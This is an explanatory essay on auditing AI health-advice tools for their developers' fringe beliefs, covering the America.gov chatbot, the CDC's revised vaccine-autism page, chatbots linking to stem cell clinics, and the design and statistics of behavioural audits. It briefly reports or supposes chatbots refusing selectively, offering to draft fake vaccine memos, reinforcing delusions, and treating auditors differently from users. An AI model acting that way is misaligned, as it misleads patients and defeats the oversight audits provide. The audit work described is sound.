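Users get more evidence from retrieval than from a hidden prompt, because the tool usually shows links to its sources. Consumer Reports advises people to follow the links and check whether the sources are trustworthy and the summary is accurate. But the links don't show which sources the tool passed over. The man could read all three sites, find that they agree, and feel reassured.

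Many tools search the open web rather than documents the developer picked one by one. The model may then choose where to search, as Grok 4 did when it searched for Musk's posts.

### America.gov

The US government's chatbot shows what can happen when the people responsible for a tool disagree with the documents it draws on. President Trump launched the chatbot, America.gov, on 29 September 2026. It runs on Google's Gemini and on Grok, and is advertised as giving "simple answers only from official government sources". Airbnb co-founder Joe Gebbia led its development. A version planned for early 2027 is meant to let people complete forms and applications, including Medicare enrolment.

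On its first day, the chatbot contradicted the president on several subjects. When the Associated Press asked whether fraud had decided the 2020 election, which Trump falsely claims to have won, the chatbot answered that official federal sources did not show this. Weissert (2026) reports in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* that it also attributed recent global warming largely to greenhouse gases from human activity, although Trump has called climate change a hoax.

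*Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) gives more examples. Trump had claimed that tens of thousands of farms and ranches went bankrupt under Joe Biden, but America.gov gave a figure of 139 bankruptcies in 2023 under Chapter 12, the part of bankruptcy law for farmers. It also contradicted his claim that the United States was requiring 72 "jabs" for children, explaining that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issues guidance for clinicians and that, with combination vaccines, children need fewer injections than the number of diseases covered.

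The chatbot was summarising documents by government statisticians and scientists, many of them written before Trump returned to office, so it could have given these answers even if its developer agreed with him. A tool restricted to official sources therefore reflects the views of the officials who wrote them, which may differ from those of the politicians in charge.

Then the chatbot began to refuse some questions.

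| Time | What users got |
|---|---|
| 29 September, early | Answers that contradicted Trump on elections, grocery prices and other subjects |
| 29 September, while Trump was still speaking at the launch | Refusals on the 2020 election, his impeachments and his felony convictions |
| 29 September, afternoon | A refusal on grocery prices |
| 29 September, evening | Answers to such questions again |
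| 30 September, morning | Refusals for some users on the 2020 election, answers for others |
| 30 September, late afternoon | Answers again for a reporter who had met refusals that morning |

That reporter, Lotz (2026), describes the episode in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*. At about 9:15 a.m., the chatbot told her that it did not provide political commentary, "including election results". When a colleague in Arkansas asked the same question, it answered that Biden had won.

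Legum concluded that the administration had censored the chatbot, and the headline on Weissert's report blamed the White House. Neither had direct evidence of an order. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the government's personnel office, gave Lotz some innocent explanations. The questions might be on the border of what the model treats as too political, so whether it answers could vary by chance. Gemini and Grok might handle them differently. The site may also reuse stored answers for up to two hours, so users could keep getting an old refusal or answer. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that it could be chance but said the restrictions might also be steering answers towards what the president or his party wants.

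The cause is unknown. The White House told reporters only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information, and the General Services Administration, a federal agency, did not immediately respond when Lotz asked about the chatbot's restrictions.

A deliberate edit would explain why the first refusals began during the launch. But it would not easily explain why two people got different answers on the same morning, unless caching or the choice of model also played a part. The refusals were also selective. According to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), on 30 September the chatbot declined to discuss fraud in the 2020 election but still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever.

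A change in the documents probably did not cause the refusals, because official grocery prices did not disappear on Tuesday afternoon and return that evening. Restrictions on what the model may discuss are separate from its document collection. An owner who dislikes what the documents contain can use such a restriction to keep users from hearing about it, without introducing any false statements.

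#### Kennedy's hopes for AI and a doctor's test

On the day of the launch, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-time critic of vaccines, spoke at a summit of his "Make America Healthy Again" movement. He said AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country" and free them from "medical tyranny". He suggested, for example, that someone who had been told a vaccine prevents transmission might hear from AI that it doesn't.

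Zeke Emanuel, a cancer specialist and bioethicist, replied that Kennedy had misunderstood the technology. In his view, AI gathers what is in the medical literature, so people who consult it are still getting the experts' opinion. "He wants AI to mimic what he says," Emanuel told the Associated Press (Perrone, 2026, *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts*). A spokesperson for Kennedy's department answered that Emanuel was describing "one narrow use" and that the aim was to help people compare their own health data with the evidence.

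Emanuel's description fits a general model trained on thousands of medical papers. It fits America.gov less well, because a tool that answers only from government pages passes on whatever those pages contain, and Kennedy runs the departments that publish the health pages.

In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Céline Gounder (2026), an infectious disease specialist and medical correspondent for CBS News, asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics. She found that it got some things right and others wrong, and that its health answers cited agencies under Kennedy, including the CDC. She tested only one tool, just after its launch, when its answers on other subjects were changing by the hour, so a repeat might have come out differently.

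### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

For years, the CDC's page on vaccines and autism stated that studies showed no connection between the two. On 19 November 2025, ten months before America.gov opened, the agency revised the page to suggest that vaccines may cause autism, as Bloomberg Law reported in *CDC Breaks from Medical Consensus on Vaccine-Autism Link* (2025).

The new key points included the statement that "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". According to Larson (2025), a vaccine researcher who filed a formal complaint asking the government to take the page down, they also described the sentence "vaccines do not cause autism" as not evidence-based. The old sentence remained as the heading, with an asterisk, although the rest of the page contradicted it. According to KFF Health News, the asterisk led to a notice that the phrase was still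 there only "due to an agreement" with Senator Bill Cassidy. Cassidy had said he was promised that the CDC would not remove such statements from its website.

In *Autism Misinformation Endangers Us All* (2025), an autism researcher with almost 30 years in the field attributes the change to Kennedy himself. KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, reported a consistent account from Alycia Halladay of the Autism Science Foundation, who said that administrators at Kennedy's department had supplied the text and that no CDC scientist had vetted it. The department's communications director defended the revision as "gold standard, evidence-based science".

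The claim that vaccines cause autism is a fringe view. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, pointed to more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries, that found no link. Kennedy's department has been looking for a link but had found no evidence of one by August 2026, according to *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026).

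#### How the wording and the evidence mislead

The statement about what studies have "not ruled out" is hard to refute because it is trivially true. A study can show that any effect must be smaller than a certain size, but not that it is exactly zero. Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025) points out that no study has ruled out that living near turtles causes autism. The wording has some basis, because researchers have studied the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine much more closely than some others. But a parent who reads the statement on an official page will reasonably conclude that scientists have grounds for suspicion.

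The page also used evidence selectively. Its section on the MMR vaccine left out a large study that provided strong evidence that the vaccine does not increase the risk of autism, according to The Atlanta Voice. The page did mention a 2025 Danish study that found no link between aluminium in childhood vaccines and any of 50 disorders. But instead of accepting that result, it used details picked from a supplementary table to call for more investigation.

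So the page is a small skewed collection too. If a model summarised it faithfully, the slant in the summary would come from two selections, first of the material on the page and then of the page itself, and the tool's records would show only the second.

#### What a chatbot might do with the new page

Many developers would have put the CDC on a list of approved sources without questioning it. Consumer Reports similarly advises users to tell chatbots to rely only on major medical institutions, government websites and reputable journals. Chatbots also refer people to the CDC, but KFF, a health policy organisation, found that in 2023 ChatGPT named such agencies only in response to questions about COVID or vaccines. For other questions, it usually suggested trusted sources without naming them.

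Suppose a developer with no particular opinion about vaccines built a chatbot for new parents in 2024 and approved the CDC's website as a source. On the morning of 20 November 2025, the chatbot could have started giving different answers about autism. An auditor who compared its prompt, weights and list of sources from before and after that date would find no changes.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of chatbots' answers from before and after the change, but the answers might differ depending on where each chatbot gets its information. A model that doesn't search would answer from its training, and if that ended before November 2025, it would have learned the old wording and the many articles that repeat it. A chatbot that searches the open web could find the new page, the paediatricians' statement and the news reports about it, so it could describe the dispute. A tool limited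 to government sources could retrieve the new page but not the paediatricians' rebuttal, because their academy is not part of the government.

The page also contradicts itself. Retrieval software cuts pages into passages, so the heading may end up in a different passage from the key points. One parent's question might then retrieve "Vaccines do not cause Autism" and another's might retrieve the claim that this sentence is not evidence-based. The chatbot would give the two parents opposite answers and cite the same page for both. This would look like confabulation even though both answers came from the source.

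Other websites and documents may also spread the new wording. Angela Rasmussen, a virologist who co-edits the journal Vaccine, predicted in Ms. Magazine's *What to Know About the CDC’s Baseless New Guidance on Autism* that the page would be "cited as evidence, even though it's completely invented". Retrieval software can then find the wording in documents that cite the page, even in collections that exclude the CDC.

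In this case, the person who holds the belief didn't develop the chatbot and may never have heard of it. To identify him, an auditor has to trace the answer to the page and find out who edited it. An auditor who used the CDC as the reference standard would miss the problem, because the chatbot's answer would match the standard.

### Links to stem cell clinics

When a tool searches the open web, its answers can draw on slanted sources that nobody approved. Jeremy Snyder and colleagues at Simon Fraser University in Canada asked six chatbots about stem cell treatment for Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. They asked questions such as "Are stem cells good for autism?" from London, Montreal, New York, Paris and Toronto. Researchers are seriously studying stem cells, but much more work is needed to confirm that they help with these three conditions. Clinics in several countries sell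 the treatments anyway.

The 540 queries produced 5,025 links, or about nine per answer. Of these, 23.4% led to for-profit businesses selling treatments, according to SFU News' *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots* (2026). Research institutions accounted for 49.1%, news media for 11.9%, community organisations for 9.7%, and government and other public institutions for 3.7%.

| Chatbot | Links to for-profit medical providers |
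|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 53% |
| Gemini (Google) | 28% |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 4% |
| Grok (xAI) | 0.8% |

Nothing suggests that anyone at Meta believes in stem cells for autism. The clinics want customers, so they write pages that match what worried families type, and a ranking by relevance places those pages higher. Scientists have less reason to write a page that matches the wording of a question like "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?"

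The clearest sign of this was the links to clinics that don't sell stem cells. Of the for-profit links, 17.3% led to providers of applied behaviour analysis, a disputed therapy for autistic people that none of the questions mentioned. The researchers believe these clinics published pages about stem cells only to appear in related searches. The percentages work out to roughly 200 such links, slightly more than the total for all government and public institutions.

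The researchers counted links, so the percentages don't measure how often a chatbot recommended a treatment. A model can cite a clinic and still warn against it. Snyder was nevertheless struck by how the chatbots presented such information as a sort of "ground truth", with a small link to a source that looked reputable. A chatbot that cites few clinics can also still give bad answers elsewhere. Grok has the lowest figure here, but an earlier version had the largest share of highly problematic answers in the BMJ Open audit.

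The range, from 0.8% to 53%, suggests that companies can do a lot about this through their choice of search engine and how they filter results. A company may leave the clinics in through carelessness, without believing their claims.

The same range makes a developer's beliefs harder to detect. Suppose an auditor finds that half the links in an autism advice tool lead to clinics selling stem cells. If the tool runs on Meta's chatbot with ordinary web search, about half would lead there even if the developer had no enthusiasm for stem cells. The figure would be much stronger evidence of the developer's beliefs in a tool built on Claude, where the usual share is 4%, or in one whose developer had approved every website by hand.

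## What can an outsider find out by asking the tool questions?

An outsider can use an advice tool as any customer does, but can't read its system prompt, its training examples or its list of approved sources. The outsider can still ask it questions and score the answers, which researchers call a behavioural audit. Gounder's 37 questions to America.gov were a small audit of this kind. A fuller one of the statin coach would have five steps:

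1. List the subjects on which a fringe belief would change what somebody decides.
2. Write direct questions and realistic requests for advice on each subject.
3. Ask each of them several times, in a new conversation every time.
4. Have people score the answers against a reference stated beforehand, without knowing which tool wrote them.
5. Put the same questions to the same base model without the developers' prompt, examples and documents, and compare the scores.

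Without the fifth step, a bad score reveals little about the developers. Suppose 30% of the coach's answers fail to mention the danger of stopping a statin. If the bare base model omits it in 29% of answers, the developers have hardly changed anything. If the base model omits it in only 5%, something they added is probably responsible. The New York Times made a similar comparison when it tested the public Grok against the version that xAI sells to businesses.

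Outsiders often don't know which base model a tool runs on. They can compare the tool with several popular models instead, but this gives weaker evidence because general chatbots can differ greatly from each other, as they did in their links to stem cell clinics.

### Choosing subjects and writing questions

The auditor can start by listing subjects related to the tool's purpose. For a heart-health coach, these would include statins, blood pressure tablets, aspirin, salt, supplements and chest pain. The auditor can then add claims that circulate among critics of mainstream cardiology, and anything the developers have said in public.

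Some of the subjects should be controls, on which nobody suspects the developers of an odd opinion. If the coach is more negative than its base model about statins, and just as much more negative about blood pressure tablets, its developers may simply be wary of medication in general. They may also have asked for short answers, which leave out more on every subject.

Many auditors of health chatbots write questions that patients wouldn't ask. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, a systematic review of 137 studies, found that 31% took their questions from expert opinion. About 9% used patients' questions from websites or forums, and 6% used those from social media. Another 27% gave no source for their questions.

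The wording of a question can greatly affect the answer. Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* reports another result from the January 2026 Lancet study of fabricated medical claims. The models went along with a claim about 9% of the time when it was written casually, like a Reddit post, and 46% of the time when researchers put the same claim in the formal language of a hospital discharge note. An audit of the statin coach should therefore include both "these tablets are killing my legs" and "patient reports statin-associated myalgia".

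*Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2026, *Media and Communication*) is a good model for writing questions to ask the tool. The researchers tested seven chatbots on nine conspiracy theories in late 2024, playing a "casually curious" person who had heard a claim and wanted to know more. They asked between 5 and 15 questions about each theory, depending on how complicated it was. Some questions were neutral, such as "What are chemtrails?", and others assumed the theory was true, such as "Why are chemtrails so harmful?"

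The researchers started a new chat for each theory, and they used a new account for Grok so that nobody's past activity on X could affect the answers. For an advice tool, it would be safer to start a new chat for every question.

Leading questions made surprisingly little difference. The chatbots countered the theory with facts in 78% of answers to leading questions and 73% of answers to neutral ones. So a leading question doesn't necessarily draw out a belief, and it may trigger a model's safeguards. But these were mainstream products, and a coach prompted to match the user's attitude could respond very differently to the two kinds of question, so an audit needs both.

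The answers varied much more from one theory to another. Most chatbots firmly rejected the claim that the US government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001, but they were often non-committal about who killed President Kennedy. FitzGerald and colleagues infer that companies build their safeguards subject by subject. If they are right, an auditor who finds that a coach rejects vaccine myths has learned little about what the coach will say about statins.

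### Beliefs that appear only in advice

Economists distinguish stated preferences (what people say they want) from revealed preferences (what their choices show). *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models, whose answers to a general question about principles may not match their decisions in a concrete case.

The same gap appears when people ask for advice. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) put 220 contested questions to six models, on subjects from student debt to software design. It asked each question both directly and as a request for advice from someone who faced the decision and already leaned one way. All six models pushed their own opinion more when the user asked for advice, though by very different amounts. An auditor who asked only the direct questions would have underestimated how much each model's opinion affected its advice. The questions have no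 correct answers, so the result may not apply to medical facts.

For the statin coach, the two kinds of question might look like this:

| Direct question | Request for advice |
|---|---|
| Do statins prevent heart attacks? | I had a heart attack last spring. Can you write me a daily routine for the next three months? |
| Are statins dangerous? | My legs have ached since I started atorvastatin. What should I do? |
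| Should people with muscle pain stop their statin? | I'm seeing my cardiologist on Tuesday. What should I ask her? |

The coach might answer the first direct question correctly, because its base model learned the textbook answer from thousands of documents. Asking for the daily routine is a harder test, because the coach might include walking, vegetables and a blood pressure reading but leave out the tablets.

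Ross (2026), in *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions*, describes an informal test with both kinds of question, run by a behavioural economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The direct questions included whether the vaccine can cause autism. The requests included help finding a doctor near Philadelphia who would let a parent skip the vaccine, and suggestions for what to tell a doctor in support of refusing it. ChatGPT gave evidence-based answers to the direct questions. When asked what to tell a doctor, it suggested bringing the child's medical history to the visit and offered to go through the evidence behind each concern. Its advice was consistent with its direct answers in this small test.

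Asking the tool about its own opinions is much less useful. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (0.35 against 0.24). If an auditor asks the statin coach whether it is biased against statins, a "no" is very weak evidence that it is unbiased.

#### Risks that the answer leaves out

Direct questions also miss beliefs that show up as omissions. Suppose the tool tells the man with aching legs that muscle pain is a common complaint among people who take statins, that some feel better after a break, that gentle stretching may help, and that he should mention the pain at his next appointment. Each statement is defensible, but the tool doesn't tell him what he most needs to know, which is that stopping the drug raises his risk of another heart attack.

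To catch this, the auditor has to decide in advance what a good answer contains. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) shows how to do this on a large scale. A panel of 29 physicians reviewed 100 real cases in which one doctor had asked a specialist for advice, and rated each possible action as beneficial or harmful. A tool therefore loses marks for omitting a necessary action as well as for recommending a dangerous one. The researchers also calculated how much harm would result from doing nothing.

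Omissions are very common even in tools whose developers have no odd beliefs. In *IatroBench* (2026), which tested 31 models on 100 such consultations, omissions made up 76.6% of the clinical errors. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), a journal editorial, mentions chatbots that left out emergency precautions when asked about miscarriage. So one missing warning from the statin coach is weak evidence of a fringe belief. The auditor needs to compare how often the coach and the base model leave it out.

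### Scoring the answers

For the man with aching legs, the reference might require advice not to stop the drug before talking to his doctor, a mention of the heart attack risk, and the possibility of a lower dose or a different drug. The scorer checks whether the answer includes each one, which is easier to do consistently than rating how slanted the whole answer seems.

Some kinds of slant need their own category when coders classify a tool's answers. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) uses four: treating one position as the only defensible one, using loaded wording, leaving out one side's facts, and making moral judgements that go beyond the evidence. The conspiracy audit by FitzGerald and colleagues used ten, including "bothsidesing", which means presenting a debunked claim and the verified account as equals. Coders can disagree about how to apply such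 categories. In that audit, they agreed well on eight of the ten, but only moderately on whether an answer was non-committal and poorly on whether it expressed disapproval.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had more trouble getting graders to agree in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They ran 56 conversations with ChatGPT about conspiracies, delusions and pseudoscience, and research assistants graded each reply for eight behaviours, such as flattering the user or pushing back. Two assistants' grades correlated at only 0.41, and each assistant agreed more closely with GPT-5, which graded the same replies, than with the other.

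An audit with thousands of answers will probably need a language model to score most of them, and models have their own biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) collects earlier findings that they favour longer answers and text they wrote themselves, and that fake references and rich formatting sway them. The references and formatting sway human scorers too. A model can also share the belief the audit is meant to find. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) says that on political subjects, a model's own leanings are "inseparable from its labels". If the scoring model learned alarming claims about statins in training, it may pass the coach's worst answers.

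Researchers have tried several ways to limit bias in the models that score answers. *PoliticsBench* (2026) averaged the scores of three models that lean in different directions. The three agreed closely, but they could still share a slant, and in a trial run they penalised right-leaning answers strongly. *Poli-Bias* (2026) measured whether models treat countries differently in political conflicts. It used a second model from another company to rescore every pair of answers, hid the countries' names in some of them, and compared the scores with human ones. Hiding the drug's name in answers about statins would also prevent the scorer from judging whether the advice is right, so the best check is for cardiologists to score a random sample of a few hundred answers.

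### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose the coach voices its belief in 5% of its answers about statins. If the runs are independent, the chance that it appears at least once in n answers is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

| Answers | Chance of seeing the belief at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 59 | 95% |

If a tool expresses the belief in 5% of its answers, an auditor needs 59 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If all 59 are orthodox, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 5%. A rate just under 5% may still be too high for a popular tool, since one that answers 10,000 questions about statins a year could give bad advice nearly 500 times.

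Seeing a bad answer once doesn't show that the developers caused it, because the base model may give bad answers too. Say the coach omits the heart attack risk in 30% of answers and the base model in 20%. The number of answers needed from each tool to tell these rates apart is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, meaning that if the tools were really the same, one audit in twenty would report a difference anyway. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so four audits in five would detect the difference if it exists. With 0.30 and 0.20, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 answers per tool.

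Even then the result would be fairly imprecise. An audit that found 30% and 20% would put the coach's tilt at 10 percentage points, plus or minus about 7. A stronger belief is much easier to detect. If the coach omitted the risk in 60% of answers, about 20 answers per tool would be enough.

Published audits often have too few answers to detect a modest tilt. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses* covers 290 answers to questions about vegetarian and vegan diets, but only 58 from each of five chatbots. By the formula above, that is enough to distinguish a rate of 20% from one of about 43%. The researchers found potentially harmful content from all five chatbots and no significant difference in safety between any two.

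#### False alarms

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for has to test many subjects. If there are 100 and the coach is no different from its base model on any of them, separate tests at the 5% level will still produce about five false alarms on average, which the auditor could easily publish as beliefs. If the tests are independent, the chance of no false alarms is about 0.6%.

One remedy is to require stronger evidence for each subject. Dividing the 5% threshold by 100 lowers it to 0.05%, which raises the number of answers needed to tell 30% from 20% from 290 to about 690 per tool. Another remedy, which needs fewer answers, is to use the first round only to flag subjects, then test those again with new questions. This would reduce the average number of false alarms from five to about 0.25.

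#### More questions or more repeats

These calculations assume that every answer is independent, and ten answers to the same question are not. If the coach tends to omit the risk when a user mentions aching legs and to include it when she mentions tiredness, repeating the question about legs mostly confirms what the auditor already knows. The effective number of independent answers is

N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

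where N is the total, m is the number of repeats per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. With 29 questions asked ten times each and a correlation of 0.5, the 290 answers are worth only about 53.

In practice, answers to repeats of the same question may be highly correlated. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question five times. Two runs of the same question through the chat interface were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time. For a given budget, it is therefore usually better to write more questions and repeat each a few times. This also applies to rare beliefs, because 59 repeats of one question could miss a belief that only another wording brings out.

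### Asking twice, or through another interface

Researchers often don't repeat their questions. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, a 2026 audit of advice about vitamin D deficiency in children, asked each chatbot its 44 questions once and describes the result as a "single-run, time-specific snapshot".

Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, measured how much such a snapshot can change. They took 50 questions that patients had asked on a medical consultation website and submitted each three times, in fresh sessions. They tested GPT-5.3 through ordinary ChatGPT, its health feature (ChatGPT Health) and the API, and GPT-5.4, with web search on, through ChatGPT and the API. This produced 726 answers.

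To compare two answers, the researchers divided the number of items that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either. If two answers each name five tests or treatments and share four, their overlap is 4/6, or 0.67.

| What they compared | Repeats in the same interface | ChatGPT against the API |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions, tests, treatments and referrals, GPT-5.3 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Conditions, tests, treatments and referrals, GPT-5.4 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
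| Levels of care, from self-care to calling 911, GPT-5.3 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Levels of care, GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Websites cited, GPT-5.4 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Individual webpages cited, GPT-5.4 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

When a patient asked GPT-5.3 the same question twice in the same interface (first column), about a third of the medical items across the two answers appeared in only one of them. An auditor who saw no warning in one answer might have seen it in the next. Switching from ChatGPT to the API lowered the overlap only slightly further, and for levels of care the drop could be due to chance.

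These figures are an imperfect guide to a fringe belief because Pu and colleagues counted whether an answer mentioned a treatment, so an answer recommending atorvastatin and one advising against it would match perfectly. Their study shows how much the content varies, but not how often the advice reverses.

The interface mattered more for sources and presentation. GPT-5.3's answers averaged 377 words in ChatGPT and 268 through the API. About 37% of the ChatGPT answers contained an emoji, compared with less than 1% of the API answers. Several of the formatting differences were reversed with GPT-5.4. Scorers may guess from the formatting which tool produced an answer, so an auditor who wants blind scoring should remove it.

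ChatGPT Health also failed to activate for eight of the 50 questions, and all eight were about somebody else's health. An auditor who asked about "my father's statin" instead of "my statin" would have tested a different product.

Wang and colleagues found larger differences on standard tests. Across seven systems and nine tests, answers through the API were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate than answers through the consumer interface. The researchers then added publicly circulating copies of the chatbots' system prompts to see whether the API would match the interface. The typical gap on a single test, in either direction, fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. For tools that search the web, the sources can also change. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) found that ChatGPT's product recommendations drew mostly on editorial and review sites in the consumer interface, but shifted towards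 manufacturers' own sites through the API.

For a tool built by a small team, the API doesn't even approximate the app, because a request sent straight to the base model contains none of the team's prompt or documents. The auditor has to test the coach in its app but can reach the bare base model only through the API, so some of the difference between them will come from the interface. Control subjects help correct for this. If the coach omits important risks 10 percentage points more often than the base model on statins, and 9 points more often on blood pressure tablets, only about one point is specific to statins.

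### Subtracting ordinary error

The BMJ Open audit gives an idea of how much bad advice tools give when they have no fringe developer behind them. Tiller and colleagues had two experts in each subject rate the 250 answers, 50 each from Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok. They judged 30% somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, meaning the answer could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or harm. They also looked for false balance between scientific and unscientific claims.

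Carsten Eickhoff, a professor of medical data science, reports on ScienceAlert that Grok did worst, with 58% of its answers problematic, followed by ChatGPT with 52% and Meta AI with 50%. BMJ Group's press release, *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, gives 58% as Grok's share of *highly* problematic answers, which is almost certainly a mistake. Only 49 of the 250 answers were highly problematic, or about ten per chatbot. At 58%, Grok alone would have given 29 of them, and the statistical result would have been far more extreme than the one in the paper.

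Grok's score is not evidence of what xAI's staff believe about medicine. It is based on only fifty answers, which are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 71%. Overall, answer quality did not differ significantly among the five chatbots. Grok did give more highly problematic answers than chance would predict (p = 0.038), but if the five comparisons were independent, at least one would reach p < 0.05 by luck about 23% of the time.

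The amount of ordinary error depends heavily on the subject. According to epocrates' *Confident answers, shaky facts* (2026), 22% of the answers on vaccines and 26% of those on cancer were problematic. The rate for stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance combined works out to about two-thirds. It would therefore be alarming if half of a tool's answers about vaccines were problematic, but the same rate would be better than average for the other three subjects.

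The form of the question also affects how often a tool gives problematic answers. Experts rated 32% of answers to open-ended questions highly problematic, compared with 7% of answers to closed questions, which usually had a single correct answer. Requests for advice are mostly open-ended, so an audit that uses them will find more errors in any tool, whether or not its developer holds a fringe view.

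An auditor therefore can't just subtract 49.6% from the statin coach's score. Tiller and colleagues wrote their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, so neutral questions would probably have produced fewer errors. They also tested free versions of the chatbots from early 2025. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* tested newer tools and found inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers about a wrist injury. Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave four each, ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity gave none, and none of the 44 answers contained potentially harmful advice. An earlier study by Draelos and colleagues, summarised in *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, used patients' questions and found that the share of problematic answers ranged from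 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama.

Because the range is so wide, the only safe figure to subtract is the base model's error rate on the same questions in the same week.

### What an audit can still miss

An auditor can only ask about subjects that come to mind. The three developers' view of statins is well known, so an auditor might think to ask about it. But if the developers also believed that people with heart disease should avoid dental anaesthetics, an audit would miss that belief unless someone happened to ask about a visit to the dentist. The Guardian knew what to look for in FEMM's app partly because it had found out who was funding the app.

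A longer list of subjects helps but takes longer to test. Collecting 59 answers on each of 200 subjects means asking 11,800 questions. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours to avoid overloading the chatbots, and at that pace the audit would take about ten days. Collecting ten answers per subject would be much quicker and would almost certainly reveal a belief that appears in most answers, but it would have only a 40% chance of revealing one that appears in 5% of them. Software agents that choose their own follow-up questions can widen the search.

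Single questions also miss what happens later in a conversation. In one test by Kirgis and colleagues, another language model played a user with suspicions about a vaccine. As the conversation went on, ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, offered to draft a fictional whistleblower's memo about tampering with vaccine vials and then a fake official denial. An auditor who asked only whether vaccines are safe would probably not have seen either offer.

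The tool may change before the auditor publishes. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 through the API in October 2025 and compared the result with somebody else's test from that August. In August, the model's replies had shown roughly ten times as much bad behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, as good behaviour. By October the ratio had reversed, though the company had kept the same name for the model.

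Auditors can't prevent this, but they can keep every answer and record when and how they got it. Following a reporting guideline called the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models* reports each model's exact identifier, the access route, dates, prompts and scoring procedure. To keep changes over time from distorting a comparison, Wang and colleagues sent each question to the interface and the API within seconds of each other. An auditor could do the same with the statin coach and its base model, then repeat a small part of the audit every month.

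A tool may also treat auditors differently from its users. A developer could write in the system prompt that anyone who seems to be a journalist or researcher should get the official guidelines. None of the tools described so far shows any sign of this, and developers who sincerely believe they are helping people have less reason to do it than a fraudster would. The difference could also arise without any intention to deceive. Wang and colleagues spread their runs over several accounts because companies may send different accounts to different versions of a model without announcing it, for instance to test a new one.

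Precautions that make an audit more controlled can also make it less realistic. Auditors use new accounts, switch off the chatbot's memory and start fresh chats, but many users have months of history that the tool draws on. Pu and colleagues cite a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT tailored its health answers to a man's religious identity and failed to recommend immediate care when he had a pulmonary embolism. A test from an empty account could not have reproduced this, whether or not the allegation is true.

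An auditor could get closer to real use by asking a few hundred ordinary users of the coach to share their questions about statins and the coach's answers. The auditor could then send the same questions from a test account and check whether the advice matches.

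## What do the developer's records and the model's internals add?

An auditor who can only question the statin coach has to guess which subjects to ask about, and may need hundreds of answers to measure a small bias. If the auditor could also read the developers' files, they might find the sentence about statins in a minute. Researchers can also examine the model itself, which is useful when a belief exists only in the weights.

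### What to look for in the files

A system prompt is usually a few pages at most, so an auditor can read all of it. Its edit history is often more informative than the current text. Many developers keep their files in version-control software, which stores every edit with its date, the account that made it, and the wording before and after. The coach's history might show that one founder's account added the sentence about statins on 6 March, in an edit labelled "small fixes".

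Anthropic publishes the system prompt for its chat product, and xAI publishes Grok's with a history of edits. This helps an auditor only if the published prompt is the one in use, and xAI's collection lacked a line that the company later blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts. A developer could attach a fingerprint of the prompt to each answer. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the prompt's text, and it changes if any character changes. The auditor would compute the code for the published prompt and check that the two match. This would catch a developer who forgot to update the published prompt, but not one who fakes the fingerprints.

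For a rule base, the auditor needs a record of who wrote each rule, when, and on what evidence. Suppose the rule-based coach has 400 rules, of which 385 cite a guideline, 12 cite a trial and three cite nothing. The auditor should start with those three. The auditor should also read some of the cited studies, since Watson for Oncology sometimes backed a recommendation with a study of a different kind of patient.

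Checking retrieval requires a log of the passages the software fetched for each answer, not just the list of approved websites. The log would show whether the hospital leaflet in the coach's collection ever reached the model.

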